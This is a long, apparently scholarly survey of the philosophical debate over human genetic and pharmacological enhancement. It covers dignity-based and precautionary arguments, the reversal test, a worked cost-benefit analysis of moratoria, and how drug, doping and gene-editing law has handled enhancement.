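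1. People have equal rights because they have the same nature. In Thomas Jefferson's image, nobody is born with a saddle on his back, and nobody is born "booted and spurred" to ride him.
2. Women and African Americans won political rights as other people came to see that they did not lack the intelligence or character that supposedly qualified white men.
3. If parents can buy genetic improvements, elites will buy them first and pass them on, and human beings may stop being so alike.
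4. The law should therefore steer genetic technology towards therapy and away from redesigning people.

In the book, Fukuyama called this shared nature Factor X, meaning what remains of a person after setting aside race, sex, wealth, talent and other accidental traits. Passages copied in *Notes on ‘Our Posthuman Future’, by Francis Fukuyama* show that he refused to equate it with reason, moral choice, language, consciousness or any other single quality. He described it as "all of these qualities coming together in a human whole", and he held that every member of the species has the genes to become such a whole.

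Fukuyama's refusal to equate Factor X with a single quality was sensible in one way, because any single quality would leave somebody out, such as a newborn who cannot yet reason. But the refusal makes it very hard to say what would damage Factor X. The girl with the better memory still has reason, language, a conscience and the full range of human emotions, which Fukuyama thought at least as important as reason. If Factor X is all these qualities together, she still has it.

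The first premise is harder to defend. Jefferson himself rejected it at least once, in an 1809 letter to the French bishop Henri Grégoire about the abilities of black people. He wrote that "whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights", and added that Isaac Newton's superior understanding had not made Newton the lord of anyone else. Fukuyama told his audience that genes account for about half of IQ, but he did not conclude that clever people have more rights.

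The philosopher Allen Buchanan gave the best reply in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), where he treated moral status as a threshold. Anyone who can give and respond to reasons is a person, and doing so brilliantly does not make someone more of a person. On this view, an enhanced person would have the same moral status as everyone else. Bostrom made a similar point from history. Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to people who are not white, without taking it away from anyone else.

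But Jefferson went on owning slaves, which suggests that the principle achieves little by itself. Fukuyama's argument still holds up as a political prediction. People who deny others their rights have usually claimed, falsely, that those others were inferior by nature. If only the rich bought enhancements for several generations, such claims might have more factual support.

The legal scholars George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi feared that an enhanced species and the old one would try to enslave or exterminate each other. Bostrom thought existing laws and institutions could cope with that risk. He pointed out that the tallest 90 percent of the population could already gang up on the shortest 10 percent, but they do not. Height is a poor comparison, because tall people do not marry only each other or own most of the land, as a hereditary elite might. The remaining worry, though,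 is about how large the gains are and who gets them, so it is no reason to object to a gain that everyone shares.

### Children made to order

Jürgen Habermas, the German social philosopher, located the harm in the relationship between the person who designs and the person designed, so a single enhanced child would be enough to produce it. He also wanted an argument that did not depend on religion or on the status of embryos, a question he thought philosophers had circled without result. Habermas (2003), in *The Future of Human Nature*, reasoned like this:

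1. To live freely and deal with others as an equal, a person must be able to see herself as the "undivided author" of her own life.
2. Parents who bring up a child with some purpose in mind must work through words and reasons, so she can dispute the purpose at the time or throw it off later, with the help of psychoanalysis if necessary.
3. Parents who put the purpose into her genes give her nobody to argue with.
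4. They cannot know in advance that she will share the purpose.
5. So they may not choose her traits, except to spare her an evil so extreme that anyone could assume her consent.

He acknowledged the argument's weak points. He saw no loss of freedom if a child designed to have a talent for music made that talent her own. He also asked why people should not get used to being designed and shrug it off with a "so what?". The argument depends only on the possibility that a child will hate the plan.

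Bostrom replied that a genetically enhanced child would have as much choice as one whose genes came by chance, and probably more, since health and intelligence create more options than they remove. He recalled that people in the 1970s had predicted severe psychological damage to IVF children who learned how they were conceived, and that the damage never came. Pugh (2014), in *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom*, thought the point about choice did not answer the objection, because a person can have more options and still be less free to take the one she wants. A girl whose parents engineered her to play the violin may have dozens of careers open to her but still feel that her own body commits her to one of them.

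A Metapsychology review of Habermas's *The Future of Human Nature* objected that he wrote of genetic "programming" when a genome is only one of many influences on how a person develops. Pugh denied that the argument relies on genes fixing anyone's fate, and he seems right, because a parent's hopes can weigh on a child even if the gene did very little. But a gene with little effect is also easier to ignore. The argument is strongest against powerful changes aimed at one way of life, and much weaker against a better memory, which a child could use in law, botany or many other careers.

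Defenders of what they called liberal eugenics had already conceded the stronger part of the dignity argument. In Sandel's account of their view, the state stays neutral about what sort of children people have, and parents may choose only traits that add to a child's capacities without biasing her choice of life. This rule would allow a gene that improves memory but probably not a body built for one sport.

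Habermas also drew an argument from Hannah Arendt's idea that each birth is a new beginning. He suggested that people experience themselves as free partly because their lives began with something no other person controlled. Pugh gave the best reply. Parents who remove a disease gene also take control of that beginning, and Habermas allowed them to do it. He could answer that curing a disease imposes no values on the child, but health is itself a value, and some deaf parents do not regard deafness as an affliction. The appeal to birth therefore rules out treatment as well as enhancement, unless Habermas uses his point about consent to distinguish them.

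Habermas's claim about equality is harder to answer. He argued that ordinary children outgrow their parents' authority, but a designed child can never "draw up a design for its designer". John Harris, who defended cloning, held people responsible for what they decline to do as well as what they do. By that standard, parents who leave a child's genes to chance when they could improve them have also decided something for her, and she may reproach them for it. Habermas accepted that omissions count once the practice of enhancement exists. If so, parents cannot restore the old relationship by individually choosing not to enhance, and only a rule that takes the choice away from all parents could. That gives legislators a reason to prefer a general ban to leaving the matter to conscience, though it does not show that preserving the old relationship justifies a ban's drawbacks.

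Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher, thought parents often ought to make the choice Habermas wanted to forbid. His principle of procreative beneficence (2001) holds that parents who can choose among possible children should choose the one they expect to have the best life. He applied it to intelligence as well as disease, but thought parents should be legally free to ignore it. His main case was embryo selection, where the girl with the better memory has little to complain of, because without the selection a different child would have been born. Habermas still objected to selection because only the parents set the criteria. Savulescu's principle is most convincing when two embryos differ only in a serious disease, and less convincing for memory, because parents would have to know which life would go better, and people with excellent memories are not obviously happier.

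Sandel rejected arguments from the child's autonomy for two reasons. The first was that no child chooses her own genes, and without design, chance determines them. This does not adequately answer Habermas, who never supposed that children choose their genes and objected only to someone else choosing them. Sandel's second, better reason was that concern for a child's autonomy cannot explain why people are also uneasy about adults who enhance themselves.

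Sandel faulted the parents. He thought parents should love a child whatever her talents, and that they learn to do so because they cannot choose what they get. He called this attitude an "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he borrowed from the theologian William May. Parents who design a child, he argued, are trying to master what they should accept as a gift, so enhancement is objectionable even if the child is healthy, free and grateful. He also argued that successful people owe something to the less fortunate because talent is luck, and he feared they would forget this once talent became something people chose.

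But a girl whose parents chose a better memory for her did nothing to earn it. She was lucky, just as people born with good genes are, and she owes the less fortunate as much as they do. Sandel's point about solidarity therefore applies better to adults who enhance themselves than to designed children, his main subject.

Sandel conceded that genetic enhancement resembles the tutoring, coaching and piano lessons with which ambitious parents already push their children, and he condemned the excesses of both. The philosopher Frances Kamm replied to his central argument in 2005 that a person's bad disposition does not make the act impermissible. A vain donor, for example, may still give to a hospital, and nobody proposes to outlaw tutoring because some parents are overbearing. Sandel's argument still works as a criticism of certain parents. His forecast that people will be blamed for traits they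 could have chosen is also plausible, since a coach who now faults a basketball player for standing in the wrong place may one day fault him for being short.

### Degrading the person who is improved

Sandel and Fukuyama both sat on the President's Council on Bioethics under Kass, and the council's report on enhancement, *Beyond Therapy* (2003), adopted Sandel's language about gifts. *Beyond Therapy* also stated the main difficulty with that language, which is that nature's gifts include smallpox, malaria and Alzheimer disease, and people cannot decide which gifts to keep just by respecting what is given. To decide that, the council said, one must show that something in human nature is good in itself and that a proposed change would degrade it.

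The council's best attempt was an argument about human activity. People who improve by study or practice can see how their effort leads to the result, as when someone faces frightening things and gradually learns to cope with them. A drug acts on a passive subject, who feels the effect without understanding it as the outcome of anything she did. In the council's words, "A drug that induces fearlessness does not produce courage." Human excellence lies in the activity as well as the result, so an improvement that bypasses the activity is less fully one's own.

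That last sentence is right, and its point is hard to express in terms of safety, fairness or consent. The council was also careful about how far it applied the idea. It thought that using a drug to steady a surgeon's hand was not cheating, because the skill did not come from the drug, and it accepted that memory-enhancing drugs might help people learn. The argument therefore distinguishes aids that support an activity from those that replace it. Downloading a physics textbook into the brain, one of the council's own examples, might replace learning, whereas the girl in the memory case still has to read the book. When a drug does replace effort, the achievement is usually hollow, and people have good reason not to admire it, but that hardly justifies sending anyone to prison.

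Kass had gone further in an essay that Bostrom quotes, writing that turning a man into a cockroach would be dehumanising and that trying to turn him into "more than a man" might be so as well. Elsewhere he predicted that technical mastery of human nature would end in the drugged contentment of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Bostrom replied that Huxley's characters are not enhanced. Their rulers deliberately stunt most people's intelligence and condition them against independent thought. The novel is a good argument against using biology to make people stupid and docile, but it leaves open whether making them cleverer would degrade them.

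Nicholas Agar, a New Zealand philosopher who had been one of the leading liberal eugenicists, gave a more careful version of Kass's fear in *Humanity's End* (2010). He still accepted moderate enhancement but rejected radical enhancement, meaning gains that would take people far beyond what is now possible for human beings. He argued that some values are relative to a species, so human beings may rightly prize experiences and relationships that would mean nothing to a different kind of creature. Radical enhancement could turn people, or their children, into such creatures. Human beings therefore have good reason to refuse it, even if the creatures themselves would be glad it had happened.

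Bostrom had in effect replied five years earlier. He suggested that people who read, live in cities and survive to eighty might already look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, yet they have not lost their dignity. Agar could answer that a modern reader still recognises a hunter-gatherer's grief for a dead child, and that radical enhancement might end even that recognition. This is a fair answer, but his relativism limits what he can conclude. If posthuman values are right for posthumans, Agar has given people a reason to decline the change for themselves but little reason to stop others who want it. He does give a reason to care about the size of a change, which the other arguments about degradation mostly lack. He would not object, for example, to a better memory within the present human range.

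### Macklin, Pinker and the word itself

In 2003 the American bioethicist Ruth Macklin published an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* called "Dignity is a useless concept". She argued that the word either meant respect for persons and their autonomy, which medical ethics already included, or was an empty slogan. In effect, she kept the idea of dignity as empowerment, but called it autonomy, and rejected the idea of dignity as constraint.

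The President's Council on Bioethics answered five years later with *Human Dignity and Bioethics* (2008), published under a new chairman, the physician Edmund Pellegrino. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker reviewed the volume in The New Republic's *The Stupidity of Dignity* and noted that after 555 pages its editors admitted they had not settled what dignity was. He complained that most of the outside contributors worked for Christian institutions or wanted a larger public role for religion, and that the council had not invited Macklin. He did not mention that the volume included an essay by Bostrom, who argued that enhancement could increase dignity. The council paired that essay with a critical reply by the political scientist Charles Rubin, The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom*.

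Pinker argued that dignity is a poor basis for bioethics because what counts as dignified varies with time and place, people willingly trade dignity for other goods, as when they agree to a colonoscopy, and rulers have often used dignity to justify repression. His evidence included a passage in which Kass condemned licking an ice-cream cone in public as catlike. Pinker also found contradictions in the volume, such as the claims that slavery takes away a person's dignity and that nothing can take it away.

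Most of Pinker's criticism is accurate for only one sense of dignity. Bostrom had distinguished dignity as a quality, a worthiness that people have to different degrees, from dignity as moral status, everyone's right to a basic level of respect. A patient on an examination table loses some composure but keeps her moral status. A slave also keeps his moral status, which is why enslaving him is wrong, though his owner may well have robbed him of dignity as a quality. This distinction mostly resolves the contradiction Pinker saw in claiming both that slavery takes away dignity and that nothing can. Pinker's criticism seriously weakens Kass's remarks about table manners but hardly applies to Fukuyama, who was writing about moral status.

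Pinker's demand for evidence applies to every version of the dignity argument. He accepted that seeing someone degraded may make it easier for people to mistreat others, and he gave dwarf-tossing, which a French court had let a town ban, as a possible case. But he insisted that a legislature needs evidence of such harm before it forbids what consenting adults want to do, since anyone can imagine a bad consequence of almost anything. Nobody in these debates had such evidence about enhancement.

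Macklin's critics replied that autonomy alone cannot explain everything respect for persons requires. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* points out that if respect for persons were only respect for autonomy, voluntary slavery and dire poverty would not in themselves violate it, a result only some libertarians would accept. The paper concedes that one could fill this gap by appealing to basic rights, or could simply replace the word "dignity" with "intrinsic value".

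Another gap concerns people who cannot make choices. *Dignity as recognition respect*, a study of three British disputes over the treatment of gravely ill infants, reports that the philosopher Suzy Killmister defends dignity by tying it to the capacity to uphold one's principles. On her account, infants lack dignity but still matter morally. The paper argues for extending the concept to infants. BioEdge's *‘Human dignity’ is not ‘useless’* reports a broad consensus among bioethicists that Macklin was right. It also reports the philosopher Linda Barclay's view that the concept still has some use because dignity matters so much in health care practice.

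Macklin was probably right that philosophers could do without the word "dignity," but dropping it would not refute the arguments. Sandel's case about gifts and mastery does not need the term, and Habermas's claims about authorship and consent could be stated without it. If a legislature writes only "dignity" into a law, readers cannot tell which argument it accepted.

### One memory gene, three laws

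If the objection is to degradation, it does not apply to the girl with the better memory, because she has lost nothing and still does her own learning. A law based on this objection would forbid particular results, such as an embryo edited to produce a docile or forgetful child, regardless of the technique used or the parents' willingness. It would not restrict memory gains.

If equality needs a shared nature, the answer depends on how many other children have the gene and how they got it. One girl with the gene would not threaten equality, particularly if some people already remember as well as she does. A large gain that only rich families could afford, and that their descendants inherited, might threaten it as Fukuyama feared. A law aimed at that danger would limit the size of heritable gains or require that any approved gain be open to everyone. Fukuyama's proposal, to allow therapy and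 forbid improvement, is stricter than his argument requires, because it would also stop a modest gain that every child received. Open access could put pressure on parents, though. The President's Council on Bioethics warned that once most children had memory enhancement, other people might regard parents who refused it as neglectful.

If nobody should make children to order, parents who enhance a child do wrong even if no other child in the world is enhanced and the gain is tiny. A law based on this argument would have to forbid parents to choose any trait for non-medical reasons, whether by editing or by embryo selection, since both let parents decide. It would also forbid couples with three sons to sort sperm to have a daughter, a service that a Virginia clinic was already selling when Sandel wrote. On Habermas's reasoning, the law would not apply to an adult who had an enhancing gene added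 to her own brain cells, because she would have chosen the change herself.

Fukuyama's and Habermas's arguments conflict most sharply over a public programme that gave every child the same improvement in memory. The programme would largely meet Fukuyama's objection, because people would still share a nature. Habermas would consider it no better than leaving the choice to parents. He argued that a democratic vote could not make such choices acceptable, because a state that set genetic goals for its citizens, beyond preventing evils that everyone recognises, would intrude on the freedom it exists to protect.

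## The precautionary arguments against enhancement, 1998 to 2010, and the replies

Unlike the dignity arguments, the precautionary argument is about the risk that enhancement would fail, or would succeed and have irreversible consequences. Someone who sees no indignity in giving a girl a better memory can still worry that her descendants will inherit the change and that nobody knows how it will affect them.

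### From pollution to the human genome

The precautionary principle began as a rule about the environment. The American law professor Cass Sunstein traced it to German policy of the mid-1970s. His *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) reported that some version of it appeared in at least fourteen international documents. The best-known version is the weak form in the Rio Declaration of 1992.

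A much stronger version came from a January 1998 meeting of scientists, officials, lawyers and environmental campaigners at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The *Wingspread Statement*, published by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened the meeting, covers every threat of harm to health or the environment, not just serious ones, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The participants wanted precaution in "all human endeavors", so their rule was not limited to chemicals.

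Hans Jonas had already given a reason to apply such a rule to human beings. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) he argued that when a technology could affect the whole future of humanity, people should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one. In his view, people may gamble with their own goods but have no right to stake everything that belongs to others, including people not yet born. He added that evolution proceeds by small steps and never risks everything at once, while technology takes large steps and leaves little time to correct mistakes. In an earlier essay he had called cloning a person a crime that nobody must commit "even once", which would rule out any trial.

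### A treaty to preserve the species

Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, turned the Wingspread rule into a draft treaty. They argued that the only way to shift the burden of proof is to outlaw the activity, so that anyone who wants to go ahead must first get the law changed. The ban had to be international because scientists can move. When American lawmakers threatened to stop the physicist Richard Seed from cloning people, he talked of opening a clinic in Mexico or joining a project in Japan.

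The proposed Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species would have required states to ban starting a pregnancy by cloning, or with an embryo or reproductive cells carrying a deliberate heritable change. It would also have required them to supervise fertility clinics, and no state could have joined with reservations. Its articles did not ban research cloning.

The three authors thought the danger to the first children was reason enough for the treaty. They also offered an argument about the species, which they said had received the least attention:

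1. If parents may choose a child's entire genome by cloning, the law can hardly stop them from choosing single genes, so cloning will lead to attempts at "better" children.
2. If the attempts succeed, a new species or subspecies of human being will emerge.
3. The two species may then try to enslave or kill each other.
4. Genetic engineering of this kind is therefore a potential weapon of mass destruction, and the whole species should decide whether to allow it.

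History gives some support to the third step, since people have often used much smaller differences to justify killing. It has no bearing on the second step, which is the weakest. A girl with a better memory could still have children with anyone, and anything like a new species would require a great many changes over generations in which the two groups rarely married. The paper called the potential for genocide "predictable" but didn't estimate how likely it was.

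They were also vague about how anyone could meet the burden of proof. Also in 2002, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences recommended a ban on reproductive cloning, with a review within five years. The panel would reconsider the ban only if the procedure looked safe and effective and a broad national discussion favoured a rethink. The draft treaty had a secretariat but no review date and no standard of proof. The paper proposing the treaty argued that only a body representing everyone could decide to alter the species, and that the United Nations was the only candidate. It conceded that cloning might save humanity if a catastrophe left everyone sterile, but the treaty's articles made no exception for that. The ban was in practice permanent, and the treaty's preamble appealed to human dignity as well as to danger.

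Gregory Stock, a biophysicist who favoured genetic enhancement, argued that no such treaty could hold, because every country would have an economic reason to defect and capture the market. Nobody has been able to test his prediction. The UN talks on a much narrower treaty failed before any market existed, because governments disagreed about embryos.

### Can precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein objected to strong precaution because it "leads in no direction at all", not because it is too strict. There are risks on every side, and the principle, applied consistently, forbids all of them. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, a shorter version of his argument, makes clear that his target is the strong form of the principle.

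The draft treaty is an example. If a man and a woman both have sickle cell anaemia, every embryo they conceive together will have the disease, so embryo selection cannot help them. Heritable genome editing, if it worked, might be their only way to have a healthy child who is genetically theirs. A ban therefore also threatens human health, and under the Wingspread rule its supporters ought to prove that it will do no harm. They cannot, so the rule forbids the ban as well as the editing. Annas and colleagues considered such couples and replied that editing might fail or injure the child, which is true but shows only that both choices are risky.

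A defender could answer that the principle applies to new activities, and that leaving a gene alone is not an activity. Sunstein thought people found this distinction natural for bad reasons. They feel losses more keenly than gains of the same size, and they wrongly assume that nature is benign. They also dwell on risks that come easily to mind, neglect how improbable some of them are, and ignore the side effects of regulation. The principle seems to give guidance because these habits lead people to overlook some of the risks.

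His explanation is plausible, but it doesn't refute the distinction. Many people hold a doctor more responsible for a child she injures than for a disease she fails to prevent, and they may be right. But that is a view about responsibility, which counting risks can't establish, and anyone who relies on it should defend it as one.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a more promising defence in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general guide to life maximin is absurd, since nobody who followed it would cross a road to buy lunch. But John Rawls, who used the rule in his theory of justice, had restricted it to special conditions, and Gardiner adapted them. Caution is reasonable when:

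- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- some of the options could end in a way that people cannot accept;
- people would lose little that they care about by taking the cautious option.

Gardiner added that the feared outcomes must be realistic, so that nobody can halt a technology by inventing a far-fetched disaster. The first condition matters because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains, ordinary decision theory works well when people can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. Gardiner's rule is meant for cases where they can't.

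This largely avoids Sunstein's objection but covers fewer cases. A heritable gain in height would suit caution well, since the long-term effects are unknown and a world of taller people would be hardly any better. The couple with sickle cell anaemia would lose a great deal through caution, so for them the third condition fails. Intelligence is the disputed case. If cleverer people might prevent a pandemic that would otherwise kill millions, forgoing enhancement also has an unacceptable worst outcome, and maximin no longer clearly favours caution. The parties would also disagree about which outcomes are realistic, since "Protecting the Endangered Human" treats genocide as a serious prospect and Bostrom did not think it was one.

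Philosophers have continued to dispute the repair. *There is no core to precaution* used examples from navigation to argue that no single rule captures what careful people do. Stewart, in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, later extended proofs that some versions of the principle conflict with other criteria for good decisions. His results cover cases with unknown probabilities, where defenders had hoped to avoid such conflicts. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) based precaution instead on the claim that people may reasonably give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the odds. If so, precaution does not depend on the odds being unknown, but its defenders must say how much extra weight is reasonable.

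### The proactionary principle

Max More, a philosopher who led the transhumanist Extropy Institute, wanted to replace precaution. He based his draft of *The Proactionary Principle* largely on discussions at an online summit the institute held in 2004. He began from the claim that people's freedom to innovate is highly valuable, even critical, to humanity. Under the version quoted in Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle* (2004), anyone who proposes a restriction should judge risks by the available science and account for the losses the restriction would cause, including missed opportunities.

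The demand to count both sides is sensible, and it is close to what Sunstein wanted. More's rules for ranking threats are less convincing. In an archived copy of *The Proactionary Principle*, he tells decision makers to choose the measure with the highest expected value by putting immediate threats before distant ones, more certain threats before less certain ones, and irreversible effects before temporary ones. These instructions can conflict. A 1% chance of losing 100,000 lives is less certain than a sure loss of 100 lives, but its expected loss is 1,000 lives, ten times as many. A harmful heritable change could be distant, uncertain and irreversible, so More's ranking gives no clear answer in the case that most worried his opponents.

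More also wanted every restriction to include a trigger that would make decision makers revisit it once conditions had changed. This closely resembled the expiry date that Clinton's bioethics commission had proposed for its cloning ban. An advocate of innovation and a cautious government panel could agree on reviewing restrictions because both expected new evidence to matter.

### The reversal test

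Bostrom and Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, suspected that much of the opposition to enhancement came from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) begins with evidence that the bias is common. In one study, researchers offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. One group was used to a reliable supply and another to an unreliable one. About 60% of each group chose the combination they already had, and fewer than 6% chose the one the other group had.

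Their test works like this for intelligence, assuming a method that is medically safe:

1. A critic judges that raising everyone's intelligence would on balance make society worse, perhaps because people would invent deadlier weapons.
2. Ask the critic whether lowering everyone's intelligence would make society better. Almost everyone says no.
3. The critic now believes that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a little more and a little less would both be worse.
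4. Intelligence can take a wide range of values, and only a few of them can be local optima. It would be a surprising coincidence if human beings happened to be at one.
5. The critic should therefore explain why they are. If no good explanation turns up, there is reason to suspect bias.

The test does not prove that more intelligence would be good, and people can oppose a change and still pass it. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit and would require altering clothes, cars and doorways, so it is reasonable to prefer the present height. Sandel may pass too, since he seemed to think parents already control their children too much. The President's Council on Bioethics did less well. It worried that much longer lives might be worth less and said it would not want shorter ones, but it never explained why the present lifespan should be about right.

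Bostrom and Ord considered four reasons a critic might give for opposing an increase in human intelligence. One is that evolution may already have set the right level. Another is that the change might be too disruptive, though schools would have to rewrite their lessons only once, while the gain would be permanent. A third is that people have no duty to create better-off people, but most who hold this view would still think it wrong to select embryos for severe mental disability.

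The fourth explanation was risk, the precautionary one. Bostrom and Ord replied that uncertainty allows for unexpected gains as well as losses, so it favours the status quo only if the expected losses are larger. They imagined a tribe of australopithecines, small-brained relatives of early humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen medicine, music or jokes. The example shows how hard it is to imagine benefits, but proponents of the species treaty could have replied that australopithecines went extinct.

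A second version of the test is meant to address all four explanations together. Suppose a poison gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage, so everyone takes a safe gene therapy that raises intelligence by just enough to compensate. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and people will become cleverer than they ever were. Hardly anyone would put the poison back. Bostrom and Ord argued that if the extra intelligence is welcome then, it would also have been good to take the therapy without any poison.

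This works well against the social worries, because boredom, rivalry and new weapons would be just as likely in either case. It works less well against medical risk, because by the time the poison clears, people have lived with the therapy for years and know that it has not hurt them, whereas someone deciding whether to take it in an unpoisoned world has no such experience. Bostrom and Ord had assumed a safe therapy, so this doesn't undermine their own argument, but people who appeal to precaution usually doubt that the therapy is safe. They also acknowledged that the test is weaker for very large changes, since a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum. The test therefore gives more support to a modest gain in memory than to creating a new species, which the treaty was meant to prevent.

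### Why not leave evolution's work alone?

The appeal to evolution is the most serious of the four explanations. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) give the best statement of it in *The Wisdom of Nature*, though they wanted to limit it. They compare the human body to the work of a great engineer. Doctors, who only try to repair it, may have done more harm than good until about 1900, and medical treatment still causes 2 to 4% of deaths in the United States. Since people so often fail to repair a broken brain, the argument goes, they have little reason to think they can improve a healthy one.

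Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, a colleague at Oxford, turned this into a question about any proposed enhancement: if it would be an improvement, why have humans not already evolved it? They thought there were three kinds of good answer.

Conditions have changed since humans evolved. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, which was a heavy burden when food was scarce. A change that increased both mental energy and calorie use might have been fatal to a hunter-gatherer but would suit many office workers. The width of the birth canal also limited the size of a baby's head, but caesarean sections have made that limit less important.

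Another reply is that evolution favours whatever spreads genes, and people want other things, such as contraception. Evolution would not produce an easy way to switch off fertility, so the fact that humans lack one is not evidence that they are better off without it.

Finally, evolution may have been unable to produce some improvements. A trait might need several mutations together, each harmful alone, and the right combination may never have occurred. An engineer who knows the goal could make all the changes at once.

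If a proposal has none of these answers, it probably has a hidden drawback. Bostrom and Sandberg don't readily approve of stimulants that reduce the need for sleep, because sleep does more than save energy and its other functions are poorly understood. Their question also applies well to the memory gene that Sandel described. In 2001, before he wrote, researchers had reported that mice with the same alteration were also more sensitive to lasting pain. Ordinary mice may have weaker memories partly because stronger ones would come with more pain. Even a good answer to the question doesn't make a treatment safe, since a drug may harm people in ways unrelated to why the trait evolved.

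This test is more useful than a general presumption for or against nature because it shows researchers what to look for. It also gives a precautionary halt a purpose, which is to find out why the trait is as it is before anyone changes it in people who will pass it on.

### What a five-year halt is worth

Such a moratorium is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by more than the benefits it gives up. Suppose a technology yields benefits of 10 units a year and carries a 2% chance of an irreversible loss, L, measured in the same units. A five-year moratorium gives up 50 units. If researchers use the time to cut the chance of the loss to 1%, the expected loss falls by 0.01 × L. This reduction exceeds 50 units only if L is greater than 5,000, a hundred times the benefits given up.

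The answer depends heavily on what researchers learn during the five years. If they learn nothing, the chance is still 2% when the halt ends. Society has then given up 50 units to face the same danger later, and no value of L makes that worthwhile unless postponing the loss is valuable in itself. If the research has a one in five chance of succeeding, the average saving falls to 0.2% of L, and L must exceed 25,000 for the halt to be worthwhile.

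Now suppose a rival continues with the same technology and its own 2% chance of causing the loss, which would fall on everyone. The effect of a halt by one side depends on whether the two risks have the same cause. If the technology has a hidden flaw that will do its damage as soon as anybody uses it, the rival will trigger it anyway, and the halt achieves nothing. If each developer might separately make a fatal mistake, the halt lowers the combined chance of loss from 3.96% to 2.98%, almost as large a reduction as before.

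| What happens during the halt | Average fall in the chance of loss, in percentage points | The halt pays if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Research halves the danger | 1 | 5,000 |
| Research has a one-in-five chance of halving it | 0.2 | 25,000 |
| Nobody learns anything | 0 | No value |
| A rival continues, and both face the same hidden flaw | 0 | No value |
| A rival continues, and each might make its own mistake | 0.98 | About 5,100 |
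| Both face the same flaw, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the rival joins the halt | 0.1 | 50,000 |

Stock's point about markets adds to what a country loses by halting alone. If the rival also takes half of the country's later benefits for twenty years, the country loses another 100 units, and the threshold in the case of separate mistakes rises to about 15,300.

Enhancement involves both kinds of danger. A clinic that botches an edit harms one child and perhaps her descendants, so a country that stops its own clinics prevents harm whatever its neighbours do. Annas and colleagues feared a war between species, which a single country's programme could start, so they insisted on a treaty that every country would join.

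The balance of gains and losses also favours halts that let research continue. A moratorium on cloned pregnancies sacrifices very little, and scientists can keep studying cloned animals in the meantime. By 2002, five years after Dolly, almost every scientist with an opinion believed a human attempt would be unsafe, according to that year's treaty proposal. A ban that also stopped laboratory work would sacrifice more, and scientists would learn less from it.

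Nobody in the enhancement debate could supply figures like the 2%, and someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes would accept a halt at a lower L. But a very large L does not by itself justify a halt. Suppose using the technology during those five years would also have cut the chance of another, equally large disaster by one percentage point, as Bostrom and Ord hoped greater intelligence might. The halt would then give up as much protection as it gains and still lose 50 units.

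## What the law did with enhancement and gene editing, 2001 to 2026

Legislators did very little of what either side in the enhancement debate had asked for. No country passed a general law on making healthy people cleverer or stronger, and governments never took up the proposed treaty to preserve the human species. Most countries with a policy on heritable genome editing did forbid it, usually whether the aim was to prevent disease or to enhance healthy people.

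### Enhancement without a regulator

A healthy student who takes a stimulant to study longer may well be breaking the law, though the law was not written to regulate enhancement. Under a statute Congress passed in 1970, long before the enhancement debate began, the United States puts amphetamine and methylphenidate, the usual drugs for attention disorders, in the same legal class as oxycodone because people misuse them and become dependent. A student who buys the pills from a roommate commits a crime. The law is less clear if a doctor prescribes them without a diagnosis, since doctors may generally prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved purpose. In 2009 the American Academy of Neurology advised its members that they could prescribe such drugs to healthy adults who asked for them, and could also refuse.

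In Britain, pharmacists may not sell modafinil, a narcolepsy drug that some students take to stay alert, without a prescription. But students may possess it without one, because Parliament has not listed it as a drug of abuse. Legislators who objected to enhancement would have had no reason to regulate modafinil less strictly than amphetamine, so on the four-part test the arguments about enhancement had no influence on drug law. Universities occasionally went further, as when in 2011 Duke University classified the unauthorised use of prescription drugs to improve academic work as cheating.

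Sport is the exception. The World Anti-Doping Code, which sports bodies adopted in 2003, allows the World Anti-Doping Agency to ban a substance or method that meets any two of three criteria: it can improve performance, it may harm the athlete, or it violates the "spirit of sport". The agency can therefore ban something safe. The current code describes the spirit of sport partly as the perfection of each athlete's natural talents, which is close to what Sandel and the President's Council on Bioethics had said about gifts and effort. The code lets athletes take a banned drug to treat an illness, so it also depends on the line between therapy and enhancement, which philosophers found hard to draw.

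The agency has used the third criterion cautiously. In 2006 its ethics panel judged that tents that raise an athlete's red blood cell count by simulating high altitude were contrary to the spirit of sport, but the agency declined to ban them. It had taken caffeine off the prohibited list in 2004. Even so, the code easily passes the part of the test about what a rule forbids.

Sport could ban doping because a race has an agreed purpose, and a drug that every runner takes gives none of them an advantage. Athletes also accept the anti-doping code as a condition of entry, and the usual penalty is exclusion, though Italy and Germany can also prosecute athletes who dope. These conditions don't apply to a better memory, which is useful to its owner even if everyone else has one.

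In *Beyond Bioethics* (2006), Fukuyama and Franco Furger, a colleague at Johns Hopkins University, proposed a federal agency to regulate reproductive technology, modelled partly on Britain's HFEA. Congress would have banned a few practices, including reproductive cloning and heritable modification, and the agency would have licensed others, with a preference for therapy over enhancement. Congress never created the agency. Letting it license embryo research would have required Congress to decide which embryo research was acceptable, and disagreement over that question had already stopped every cloning bill.

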